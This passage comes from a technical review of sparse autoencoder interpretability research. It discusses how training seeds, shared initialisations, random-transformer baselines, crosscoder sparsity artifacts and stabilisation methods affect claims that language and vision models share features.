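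They scored each SAE on seven measures of quality and calculated how much of the variance in each score came from the backbone. The backbone explained over 60% of the variance on five measures, and over 90% on three of those. The SAE's settings mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error.

But Gohil and colleagues varied the SAEs' hyperparameters and report no comparison between seeds. They also measured the quality of whole SAEs and did not match latents between them. Two SAEs can be equally interpretable on average and have few latents in common, just as SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds reconstruct about equally well while many of their latents differ. The result doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding, because the backbone could determine nearly all of an SAE's average scores while the seed determines many of its individual latents.

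The share of variance explained by the backbone also depends on which models are in the study. One of the five backbones, a Masked Autoencoder, learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Its SAE features showed no more spatial structure than chance, while those from the other four were strongly structured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four backbones score 0.5, the fifth scores 0, and changing the SAE's settings moves scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between backbones is then 0.04 and the variance from settings is 0.0025, so the backbone explains 94% of the total, but it would explain none if the fifth backbone were left out.

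Pythia and Mamba probably differ less than the vision backbones do, because both learned to predict the next token from the same text, while the vision backbones learned different tasks. If Gohil and colleagues had also trained each SAE from several seeds and matched the latents across seeds, they could have tested whether models that learned different tasks share fewer features than two SAEs on one model do.

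Gohil and colleagues found that reconstruction error and performance on later tasks diverged substantially across backbones, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the error and how well the SAE preserved performance. They conclude that reconstruction error alone can't be used to compare vision SAEs. So even if such a test used one SAE from each model with equal reconstruction error, the two might preserve different amounts of what their models use.

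## When does the method itself create or hide a shared feature?

Shared starting weights probably explain the high decoder cosines in McCann's experiments and in the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues, but in both cases this is an inference from the results. For Gemma Scope, DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE started from the same seed.

### One seed for every layer

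The shared seed matters most for comparisons between layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used Gemma Scope to follow features through the layers of Gemma-2-2B. They matched the latents of two layers' SAEs one to one by minimizing the squared differences between their weights, so they needed no text for the matching.

Activations grow from layer to layer, so the weights were first adjusted for scale. Each JumpReLU latent has a threshold $\theta$, and the thresholds grow with the activations. Dividing a latent's encoder weights by $\theta$ and multiplying its decoder direction by $\theta$ leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the length of the decoder direction reflect the size of activations at that layer.

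Balagansky and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare the published descriptions of the matched latents. Almost none were rated the same in the first layers, but the share rose after layer 10. From there, matches stayed similar in meaning for about five layers. The researchers also skipped a layer by encoding the activations at one layer, reordering the latents according to the matching, and decoding them with the next layer's SAE. Beyond layer 10, this did little harm to the language model's predictions.

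Paulo and Belrose think these results are "likely dependent" on the shared seed. If two SAEs have the same shape and starting weights, latent 500, for example, starts out in the same direction in both. As in the pruning study, latents that rarely activate may then match because training has hardly changed them.

A shared seed can also produce matches between latents that do move. In the earlier example of a plane with several equally good divisions, two SAEs learned different divisions and none of their latents matched. Two SAEs trained on neighbouring layers from the same starting weights would probably learn the same division, so all their latents would match. Both layers contain the plane, but the SAEs would divide it the same way because they share a seed.

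Features that really persist from one layer to the next would also produce matches. A direction that one layer adds to the residual stream is still there at the next layer unless something removes it.

Two of Balagansky and colleagues' results suggest that the seed isn't the whole explanation. First, the error was high when they paired latents by index instead of matching them. If most latents had stayed close to their starting directions, latent 500 in one SAE would have resembled latent 500 in the other. Second, the early layers matched worst, even though their SAEs also shared the seed. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to large differences between those SAEs in the number of active latents per token.

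In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents with a counterpart in the next layer (a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) were mostly stable. Matches that exist only because of a shared start should be concentrated among unstable latents, which almost never appear from a different start. So cross-layer matches in GPT-2 seem to reflect the activations. This doesn't rule out matches caused by a shared start in Gemma Scope, which covers a different model with a different type of SAE.

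A simple check for whether two SAEs started from the same initialization needs only their published weights. If their latents are in unrelated orders, a one-to-one matching will pair on average only one latent with the latent of the same index, whatever the dictionary size. Hundreds of same-index pairs among 16,384 latents would be clear evidence of a shared initialization, though some of those latents might have matched without it.

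Retraining would settle how much the match rate depends on the shared seed. Someone could train a new SAE on layer 20 with the same data and recipe but a different seed, then match it with the existing SAE on layer 19. If the match rate fell from 60% to 35%, the shared seed would explain much of the original figure. But if two SAEs trained on layer 20 with different seeds matched at only 40%, a 35% match between layers would still mean that nearly all the features an SAE can reliably find persist from one layer to the next.

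The same problem can affect any comparison between two SAEs of the same shape whose activations share a coordinate system, such as SAEs trained on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Comparisons between different models are less likely to be affected, because if their activation vectors differ in length, the same seed fills matrices of different shapes.

### Readable latents in an untrained model

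SAEs with independent starting weights can also agree because both models process the same text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They also ran a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

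| Version | Layer weights | Token vectors | Same vector each time a token occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Yes |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, at the trained scale | Trained | Yes |
| Fully randomised | Random, at the trained scale | Random, at the trained scale | Yes |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Yes |
| Control | Trained | New noise at each occurrence | No |

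A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated it. For Pythia-6.9B, these scores overlapped between the trained and randomised versions, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was also often similar between the two versions. The scores differed more in Pythia-70M. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

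A good description doesn't show that a model learned the feature. Trained weights don't guarantee good descriptions either, since the control kept the trained weights and still scored poorly. In all the high-scoring versions, each token always enters the model as the same vector.

Heap and colleagues use a simple model to explain how this could be enough. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of what is present in the text and the columns of $D$ are directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

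$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list is the same, so an SAE may be able to recover it even if the layer has learned nothing. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in small experiments random nonlinear layers preserved sparse structure and may have added some. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding sparse structure matters more in random transformers.

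The latents in the randomised models were simple. One responded to "trainers", another to "papers" and another to "tasks". Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the randomised models.

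This matters for universality because two untrained models with different weights would receive the same $z$ from the same text. If their SAEs each had a latent for "trainers", the two latents would activate on the same tokens and have a correlation close to 1. Some of the matches between trained models must arise this way. The strongest matches that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba were mostly latents for single tokens, which SAEs also learn from random transformers.

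Those matches are real, because both models represent the tokens, but they follow from the text and the shared tokenizer and would exist even if the models had learned nothing in common. To measure how much agreement comes from learning, a researcher could match SAEs trained on randomised versions of both models and use that match rate as the baseline instead of the usual chance rate.

### Seed agreement separates trained from random, up to a point

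Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from several seeds on a trained GPT-2 and on a randomly initialised one, with the same architecture and SAE settings. On the trained model, a large group of latents was stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds. On the random model, the stable share was far smaller and most latents were unstable, although many of them still had descriptions that predicted their activity well.

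Agreement between seeds can therefore reveal something that description scores do not. In this setting, neither the SAE's training procedure nor GPT-2's architecture is enough to produce a large stable group.

The large drop in the stable share is a little surprising. If a random transformer keeps a consistent vector for every token, SAEs with different seeds might be expected to find the same token latents. One possible reason they didn't is that the dictionary was too small. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each may have covered a different selection of tokens. Song and colleagues saw this happen on artificial data with far more features than latents. Heap and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-6.9B had 262,144 latents, enough for every token to have its own. If dictionary size is the reason, SAEs trained on a random model with a dictionary that large would match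 much more closely across seeds, and stability would no longer distinguish random models from trained ones so sharply.

Even in a trained model, finding the same latent across seeds doesn't prove that the model uses it in its computation. SAEs trained with different seeds can all learn anything that is prominent in the activations. For example, we could edit GPT-2 so that one layer adds a fixed direction to every activation for the word "the" and all later weights ignore that direction. SAEs from every seed would probably find the direction, but removing it wouldn't change the model's output.

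Trained token embeddings are another source of agreement between SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found stable latents for single words as well as more abstract ones, and a single-word latent could come directly from the embedding. The random model they compared with GPT-2 also had random embeddings, so the comparison can't separate what GPT-2's layers compute from what its embeddings already contain. Training SAEs from several seeds on Heap and colleagues' version with trained embeddings and random layers could separate the two.

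SAEs may also agree because they share an objective. For example, the sparsity penalty encourages feature absorption under every seed, so an absorbed latent may well reappear. A causal test is a better guide than agreement here, but the deletion test on GPT-2 compared averages, so it doesn't show what any single latent does.

### What a random model tests in a comparison of geometry

Lan and colleagues' usual baseline shuffles the pairs, but they also compared SAEs on Pythia-70M with SAEs on a randomised Pythia-70M. The random model is a stricter baseline in one respect, because it removes everything the second model learned but can still leave many token latents correctly matched.

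The measure determines what the comparison can rule out. Lan and colleagues' scores compare how the paired decoder directions are arranged. In a fully randomised model, the vectors for "king" and "queen" are no closer than those for any other two words, so the arrangement would differ from a trained model's even if every token latent had a perfect match. A low score would show that the arrangement is learned, but would provide little evidence about whether the individual matches are.

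The untrained-model control matters more for the match rate itself, particularly after filtering. Lan and colleagues' keyword filter removes many bad matches, but it favours latents tied to particular words, which can also come from an untrained model. Reporting how many pairs survive the filter when one model has random weights would show how much of the surviving share depends on learning.

### Fitting one dictionary to two models

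Researchers can avoid matching altogether by training a single set of latents on both models. In a crosscoder, a design that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, the encoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes one activation $f_j$ for each latent. Each latent has two decoder directions, one per model:

$$\hat{h}^{A} = b^{A} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{A} \qquad\qquad \hat{h}^{B} = b^{B} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{B}$$

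Every latent has the same activation in both models by construction, so there is no longer a match rate. The lengths of its decoder directions can still differ. If $d_j^{A}$ is long and $d_j^{B}$ is close to zero, the latent contributes only to model A, and researchers read it as exclusive to that model.

Universal SAEs (Thasarathan et al., 2025) give each model its own encoder and decoder but use one set of latents for all the models. At each training step, one model's encoder computes the latents, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from them. With two models, there are four encoder-decoder pairs. A feature that both models have can reduce the reconstruction error for all four pairs, but a feature that only model A has can reduce it just for the pair of A's encoder and A's decoder. If latents are scarce, training therefore favours shared features.

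There is still a strong case for joint training. A crosscoder divides a region once for both models, whereas two separate SAEs can divide it differently and appear to share no features there. It doesn't need a matching threshold, and it works when the models have different coordinate systems because each model has its own decoder directions. It also prevents variation between separate SAEs from creating apparent differences between the models.

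### How a sparsity penalty hides shared features

Although both designs build in some sharing, a crosscoder can also make shared features look exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied this with Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, which developers had fine-tuned to hold conversations. They sorted latents by the relative lengths of their decoder directions:

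$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{chat} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{base} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the base and chat directions have equal length, and 1 means that the base direction is zero. Latents with values from 0.4 to 0.6 are classed as shared, and those above 0.9 as chat-only.

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty on each latent's activation multiplied by the sum of its two decoder lengths. This can remove a weak contribution completely, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and $a$ in the base model, and the latent contributes $v$ and $u$ respectively. The loss on a token with the feature is

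$$(1 - v)^2 + (a - u)^2 + \lambda(u + v)$$

which is smallest at $v = 1 - \lambda/2$ and $u = a - \lambda/2$, or $u = 0$ if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and $a = 0.3$, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.1, so $\Delta$ is 0.94. The latent counts as chat-only although the base model has the feature at 30% of the strength. Without the penalty, $\Delta$ would be 0.85 and the latent would not be in that group.

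Minder and colleagues call the other problem latent decoupling. A feature with strength 1 in both models can have either one shared latent, at a penalty of $2\lambda$, or one latent exclusive to each model, at a penalty of $\lambda$ each. Both options give the same reconstruction and total penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1, which is what decoupling would produce.

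To detect both problems, they take a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They divide this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to chat, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. To identify the cause, they repeat the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on the reconstruction error. For the base model, the feature is in the error after shrinkage, but in the reconstruction after decoupling, because other latents supply it.

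Minder and colleagues counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio was below 0.2 for the reconstruction error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK and also averaged 100 active latents. Its chat-only latents had error ratios near zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. At every threshold tested, more of its 3,176 highest-$\Delta$ latents passed than in the L1 crosscoder. The same kinds of problem appeared in Llama 3 chat models and in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained.

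Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents mattered to the chat model. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from the real chat model's. For BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. For L1, the half with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than the other half. But when they ranked the L1 latents by the ratios, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's, so the L1 crosscoder had found the important latents but ranking by $\Delta$ had not identified them.

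For both crosscoders, the reconstruction error contained at least as much of the behavioural difference between the two models as the reconstruction did, when measured over whole responses. A short list of exclusive latents is therefore not evidence that two models are nearly the same.

In most of the seed experiments, the L1 penalty made separately trained SAEs agree more, but in a crosscoder it exaggerates the differences between models.

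### The remedy pushes towards sharing

BatchTopK reduces decoupling because a shared latent uses only one of the limited slots for active latents, while two exclusive latents use two. It also ranks latents by activation times total decoder length, so a shared latent scores higher than either exclusive one. This bias is right when the feature is shared, but it also favors merging two features that merely occur together.

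Suppose a feature is active in the chat model on some set of tokens, and a similar feature is active in the base model on 90% of them, both with strength 1. A single latent that is active on the whole set fits the base model best with a contribution of 0.9. Its average squared error there is

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$$

Two exclusive latents would avoid the error, but would need a second place on 90% of the tokens. Merging them gives a lower loss if each place saved reduces the error elsewhere by more than 0.1. The merged latent has a $\Delta$ of 0.55 and counts as shared, although the models disagree on a tenth of the tokens. The crosscoder could use another latent for just those tokens, but a limited dictionary may not have room for a rare exception. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old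 one that has become active in different places.

### Training on two copies

Minder and colleagues calibrated their ratios against latents that the same crosscoder had classed as shared. Training a crosscoder on two identical copies of one model would provide an independent reference. Every latent should then be shared, so any exclusive latent would be an error, and counting these errors would show how often decoupling occurs with that training recipe.

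Identical copies of a model can't reveal shrinkage, because every feature has the same strength in both. To test for shrinkage, one could weaken some known directions in one copy and count how many the crosscoder classifies as missing. Identical copies also can't reveal false sharing, because all their features really are shared. To test for false sharing, one could give the two copies unrelated texts. Their activations would then have no token-by-token relation, so a latent with long decoder directions for both copies would be a product of the method.

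For claims about architecture or training data, the right baseline is a pair of models that differ only in their training seed. Some of their differences will be real, so latents exclusive to one model aren't necessarily errors. But if a crosscoder finds 10% exclusive latents between two Pythia seeds and 12% between Pythia and Mamba, only the extra two points could be due to the architecture. For claims about fine-tuning, two identical copies of a model are a better baseline, because a fine-tuned model is usually much closer to its base model than a model trained from another seed would be.

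A crosscoder also starts from random weights. Joint training divides both models' activations into features in the same way, but another seed could produce a different division. A feature that looks exclusive to one model in one run might look shared in the next, so the controls and the main comparison both need several seeds.

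## Can the dependence on the seed be removed?

Several training methods make SAEs from different seeds agree more. Some bring independent runs closer to the same solution. Others give every run the same starting point or reward agreement directly, so their SAEs can agree more without having learned more about the model.

### A dictionary that always agrees

Fixing an SAE's decoder directions before training easily removes their dependence on the seed. For example, researchers could draw 16,384 random directions once, share them, and train only the encoder of each SAE. Any two of these SAEs would have a match rate of 100% by decoder cosine, even on unrelated models with the same number of dimensions, so the match rate would not measure anything either model had learned.

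Such an SAE could still reconstruct activations fairly well. As a control, Li trained SAEs on vision encoders with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. These SAEs left 18.5% of the variance unexplained at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 10.5% for ordinary SAEs, and 14.0% on SigLIP, compared with 9.6%. They also needed two to four times as many active latents as ordinary SAEs.

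A frozen dictionary has no variance, but it can have any amount of bias, so high agreement between two SAEs doesn't guarantee that either is correct. Agreement is still necessary, because low agreement limits how correct both SAEs can be. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call agreement a prerequisite for recovering a model's true features. If two seeds learn directions for the same feature with a cosine of 0.7, the directions are 46 degrees apart, so at least one of them is 23 degrees or more from the true direction and has a cosine of at most 0.92 with it.

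Nelson and colleagues also prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can still produce unstable activations. Take three latents in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Their directions sum to zero, so adding 0.5 to all three activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and two encoders could activate different latents on the same input. To prevent this, they let activations be negative and ask the decoder to roughly preserve the size of the activation list:

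$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \leq \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \leq (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions and $\delta$ is a small number. The condition has to hold only for combinations of latents that come from pairs of activation patterns in the data. Nelson and colleagues report better stability and lower reconstruction error than standard TopK. But the three directions in the plane violate the condition, because equal activations of the three decode to zero. Enforcing the condition would push an SAE away from those directions even if the model used all three.

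### Archetypal autoencoders and their starting point

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, tie the decoder directions to the data. K-means clustering first sorts activation vectors into groups and returns the centre of each group. Every decoder direction is then a weighted average of the centres $c_1, \dots, c_r$:

$$d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} w_{ij}\, c_j \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

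A relaxed version adds a correction of limited length, so the directions stay close to the data. This should reduce the differences between runs, and Fel and colleagues reported more stable dictionaries.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, trace this stability to the starting weights. The standard implementation sets each direction equal to one of the centres and uses the same centres for every run, so two runs have identical decoders before training begins. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starting points move closer together. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary.

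They tracked the distance between pairs of decoders, measured as one minus the average nearest-neighbour cosine, over 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M. The distance stayed near zero for archetypal SAEs that started from shared centres. When each run drew its own random weights $w_{ij}$, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.35. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting weights reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

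A second experiment separated the effect of the constraint from the effect of the starting point. The distances in this table use one-to-one matching, and $R^2$ measures reconstruction quality (higher is better).

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia distance | Pythia $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
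| TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE, and on Pythia it also reconstructed far better. However, the runs with a shared start began at distance zero, so 0.170 and 0.112 measure how far they drifted apart, while 0.200 measures how close two independent runs came.

Initializing with k-means centres is less arbitrary than initializing with a random dictionary because the centres come from the model's activations. One could cluster a fresh sample of activations with a new seed for every run to find out how much of the agreement between runs comes from the data.

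Cosine similarity also overstates the stability of any method that keeps its directions near the data, unless researchers first subtract the average activation. Cosines compare directions from the origin, but a model's average activation is usually far from the origin, and all the centres share that offset. The average cosine between different centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, but almost exactly zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the activations, which would solve this, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

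Their own experiments do subtract the average, so this bias does not affect the table. The experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of Pythia, with no search for better settings. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

### Putting the latents in order

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train SAEs whose latents have a fixed order of importance. The loss averages the reconstruction error over every possible cut-off $\ell$, using only the first $\ell$ latents each time:

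$$L = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \leq \ell} z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the weight on each cut-off. Early latents contribute to almost every term, so training tends to put the most useful features first. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, use the same idea with only a few cut-offs.

Ordering the latents can't by itself raise the match rate, because matching ignores order. Any gain must come from a loss that is lower for one dictionary than for others that reconstruct equally well when all their latents are used.

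Wang, Quach and colleagues used artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions to check whether SAEs learn the true features. TopK SAEs from different seeds had an average matched cosine of 0.57 with each other but only 0.48 with the true features, so they partly agreed on the wrong directions. Ordered SAEs averaged 0.66 with each other and 0.81 with the true features, with less than a third of the TopK SAEs' reconstruction error. The 0.66 is what we would expect if every learned direction had a cosine of 0.81 with its true feature and the runs made unrelated errors, since $0.81^2 \approx 0.66$.

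Ordering improved recovery in this test, but the test conditions favored it. Some features were much more common than others, which gave the data a natural order. Training also froze the latents one after another, which the language-model experiments did not do. On a second artificial data set, ordered SAEs recovered the features about as well as TopK SAEs but reconstructed the data less accurately.

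The gains were also smaller on language models. On Gemma-2-2B, the first thousand or so of 4,096 latents were more stable than in Matryoshka SAEs, but average stability over the whole dictionary was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse.

On Pythia-70M, ordered SAEs trained on two different text collections had an average matched cosine of 0.8 when they shared a seed. This score is probably high because the SAEs started from the same weights. Wang, Quach and colleagues suspect that training barely updates the later latents, and their comparisons with the starting weights support this.

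### Constraining the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty affects only the encoder. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents that matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule from under 2% to about 35%. The average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

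With the penalty, about 90% of the latents died. With 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Thirty-five percent of these, or about 600, were shared, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The shared percentage therefore rose mostly because there were fewer live latents. The researchers suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, which they could test by training an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents.

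They do not give a single figure for the effect on reconstruction, but the regularised SAEs often had some of the best combined scores on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts, up from 6.3%. Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text, then checking whether the text moves towards the latent's described meaning. The 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 regularised latents they sampled, because those had no valid description. If those latents count as failures, the success rate is 8.0%.

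The penalty depends only on the length of each encoder direction, so it can't steer every run towards the same arbitrary directions. But common features probably survive more often, because a latent that is rarely among the $k$ highest gets little training signal to offset the shrinkage. A cross-model study using these SAEs would then mostly compare common features.

Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) instead constrains how each latent's encoder direction $w_i$ relates to its decoder direction:

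$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

Adding one unit of $d_i$ to an activation vector then raises that latent's score by one. In ordinary SAEs this product is near zero for many latents, and these latents tend to be harder to interpret and match.

In SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the constraint made decoders from different seeds more similar throughout training. It also improved reconstruction in most settings and left almost no dead latents, so it had no obvious drawback. The constraint applies to any decoder direction, so it doesn't fix the dictionary in advance.

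This is better evidence of recovery than a shared start would be, although having fewer dead latents would by itself raise the average similarity. The runs also lasted only 50 million tokens, so the constraint may only speed up convergence that ordinary SAEs would reach with more training.

Changing the reconstruction loss has a clearer drawback. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, because unstable latents contribute little to ordinary reconstruction. This reduced the number of unstable latents but substantially lowered the explained variance.

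### Choosing the text, or rewarding agreement

FaithfulSAE (Cho and colleagues, 2025) trains the SAE on text that the language model generates. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of the argument, outside text can contain material unlike anything the model would produce, and training on generated text improves stability across seeds.

More suitable text could help an SAE recover features, but generated text may be less varied. If it contains fewer rare features, there will be fewer features on which SAEs trained with different seeds can differ. Testing the SAEs on the same outside text would show whether they had lost coverage. In a cross-model study, each model would generate the text for its own SAE, so the SAEs would also differ in their training data. The same-model baseline would then need a separate batch of generated text for each SAE.

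In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced an earlier method, mutual feature regularisation, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. They reasoned that features found in several runs are more likely to be real. Brzozowski and Chung note that the method doubles the training budget when it uses two SAEs.

A penalty for disagreement can help two SAEs find a feature that both would otherwise miss, but it can also make them settle on the same arbitrary division of a plane. Both outcomes lower the loss and make the SAEs more similar, so their final similarity can't be used to tell which occurred. A fairer test would train two groups of SAEs separately and compare SAEs across groups. If each group settles on its own division, agreement will be high within each group and poor between them.

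### Using several seeds on purpose

The methods so far try to make a single run more reproducible. Another approach is to combine several runs without trying to make them more alike. Gadgil and colleagues (2025) build ensembles of SAEs from different seeds by bagging and boosting. Bagging combines independently trained SAEs, while boosting usually trains each new SAE on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct.

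An ensemble covers more features because a latent that one seed misses may appear in another. If a feature has probability $p$ of appearing in one SAE, its probability of appearing in at least one of $m$ is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

With eight SAEs, this raises a 20% chance to 83% and a 5% chance to 34%. A study could therefore search for each of model A's latents in eight SAEs trained on model B. But the probability of a coincidental match rises by the same formula, from 1% to almost 8%. The same-model baseline would also need eight SAEs to search, plus the one that supplies the latents.

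Combining all the latents also keeps many near-copies of stable features and all the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues instead filter the latents, going through several SAEs in order and adding a latent to a pool only if its decoder cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each pooled direction reappears across the source SAEs, use the 16,384 most frequent directions as the starting decoder for a new SAE, and train the new SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens.

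The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary GPT-2 SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, and a modest number of source SAEs was enough to achieve this. An SAE built from the least frequent directions did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. On SAEBench, the pooled SAE scored slightly higher than a standard one at identifying concepts with single latents (0.673 against 0.656) and on automated descriptions (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly lower on two tests that remove latents to change a classifier's behaviour (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107).

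Training the source SAEs takes the most compute. Ten sources require ten times as much training as one, although a study that measures a same-model baseline already has some of them.

The pooled runs start from independent weights, so if a direction recurs across them, that is evidence that the direction comes from the activations. Pooling can still leave out real features, such as those that rarely recur because they share a plane.

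One could measure how reproducible the whole procedure is by dividing the source SAEs into two groups and building a pooled SAE from each. The match rate between the two would be the right baseline for a study that uses pooled SAEs on different models.

### Comparing regions, or sharing one dictionary

If seeds divide the same region differently, a study can compare the regions instead of the latents. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimension $r$. Their overlap is

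$$\frac{1}{r}\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and averages $r/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. For two seeds that divide the same plane differently, the overlap is 1 even though the match rate is zero. In 768 dimensions, two random planes would average less than 0.003.

This avoids the arbitrary choice between dictionaries but loses detail. If one model has three features in the plane and another has four, the overlap is still 1. Agreement is easier to reach with larger regions, and any two SAEs agree perfectly if each region is the whole activation space. The measure is most informative for small groups of related latents, and the rule that forms the groups must give similar results across seeds.

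Comparing subspaces across models also requires a shared coordinate system. The Procrustes rotation in *Features of SAEs are universal* is one way to get it. After such a rotation, one could train a single joint SAE on the activations of all the models. The models would then share a dictionary, so one could compare how each latent activates in each model without having to match latents first.

Joint SAEs, like crosscoders, favour features that the models share. If a joint SAE trains equally on five models, a feature found in only one of them appears in about a fifth as many training examples as an equally common feature found in all five. The SAE may miss that feature and make the models look more alike than they are. Both methods also require training from several seeds.

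### Why the baseline still has to be measured

A method that makes independent runs learn more of the same features also makes cross-model results more precise. For example, raising the same-model match rate $S$ from 0.42 to 0.75 would reduce the width of the possible range for the plain share of common features from 58 to 25 percentage points. With weight regularisation or pooling, however, the range applies only to the features that remain in the dictionary.

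Researchers cannot take $S$ for a new pair of models from a published stability score. Even ordinary TopK SAEs had a distance of 0.200 on Pythia and 0.433 on DINOv2 in Brzozowski and Chung's experiments. A method may also stabilize one model's SAEs more than another's. Song and colleagues recommend reporting consistency between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Later studies could use these reports as a starting point if they included the type of SAE, the training length and the matching rule.

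Starting SAEs from the same point can distort the baseline for comparing models. Suppose SAEs trained on one model match at 0.90 when they start from the same k-means centres and at 0.60 when they start independently. Two different models have different centres, so their SAEs start independently and might match at 0.54. Dividing 0.54 by 0.90 suggests that the models share 60% of their features by weight, while dividing by 0.60 suggests 90%. The first estimate is too low because the shared start raises the same-model score but not the cross-model score.

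The dictionary fixed in advance causes the opposite error. Its match rate by decoder cosine is 1 within a model and 1 across models of the same width, so the ratio suggests that they share every feature. An SAE trained on pure noise with the same fixed directions would match too, which makes the chance rate $c$ equal to 1 as well. The corrected ratio is then

$$\frac{C - c}{S - c} = \frac{1 - 1}{1 - 1}$$

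which is undefined, as it should be for a comparison that contains no information about the models.
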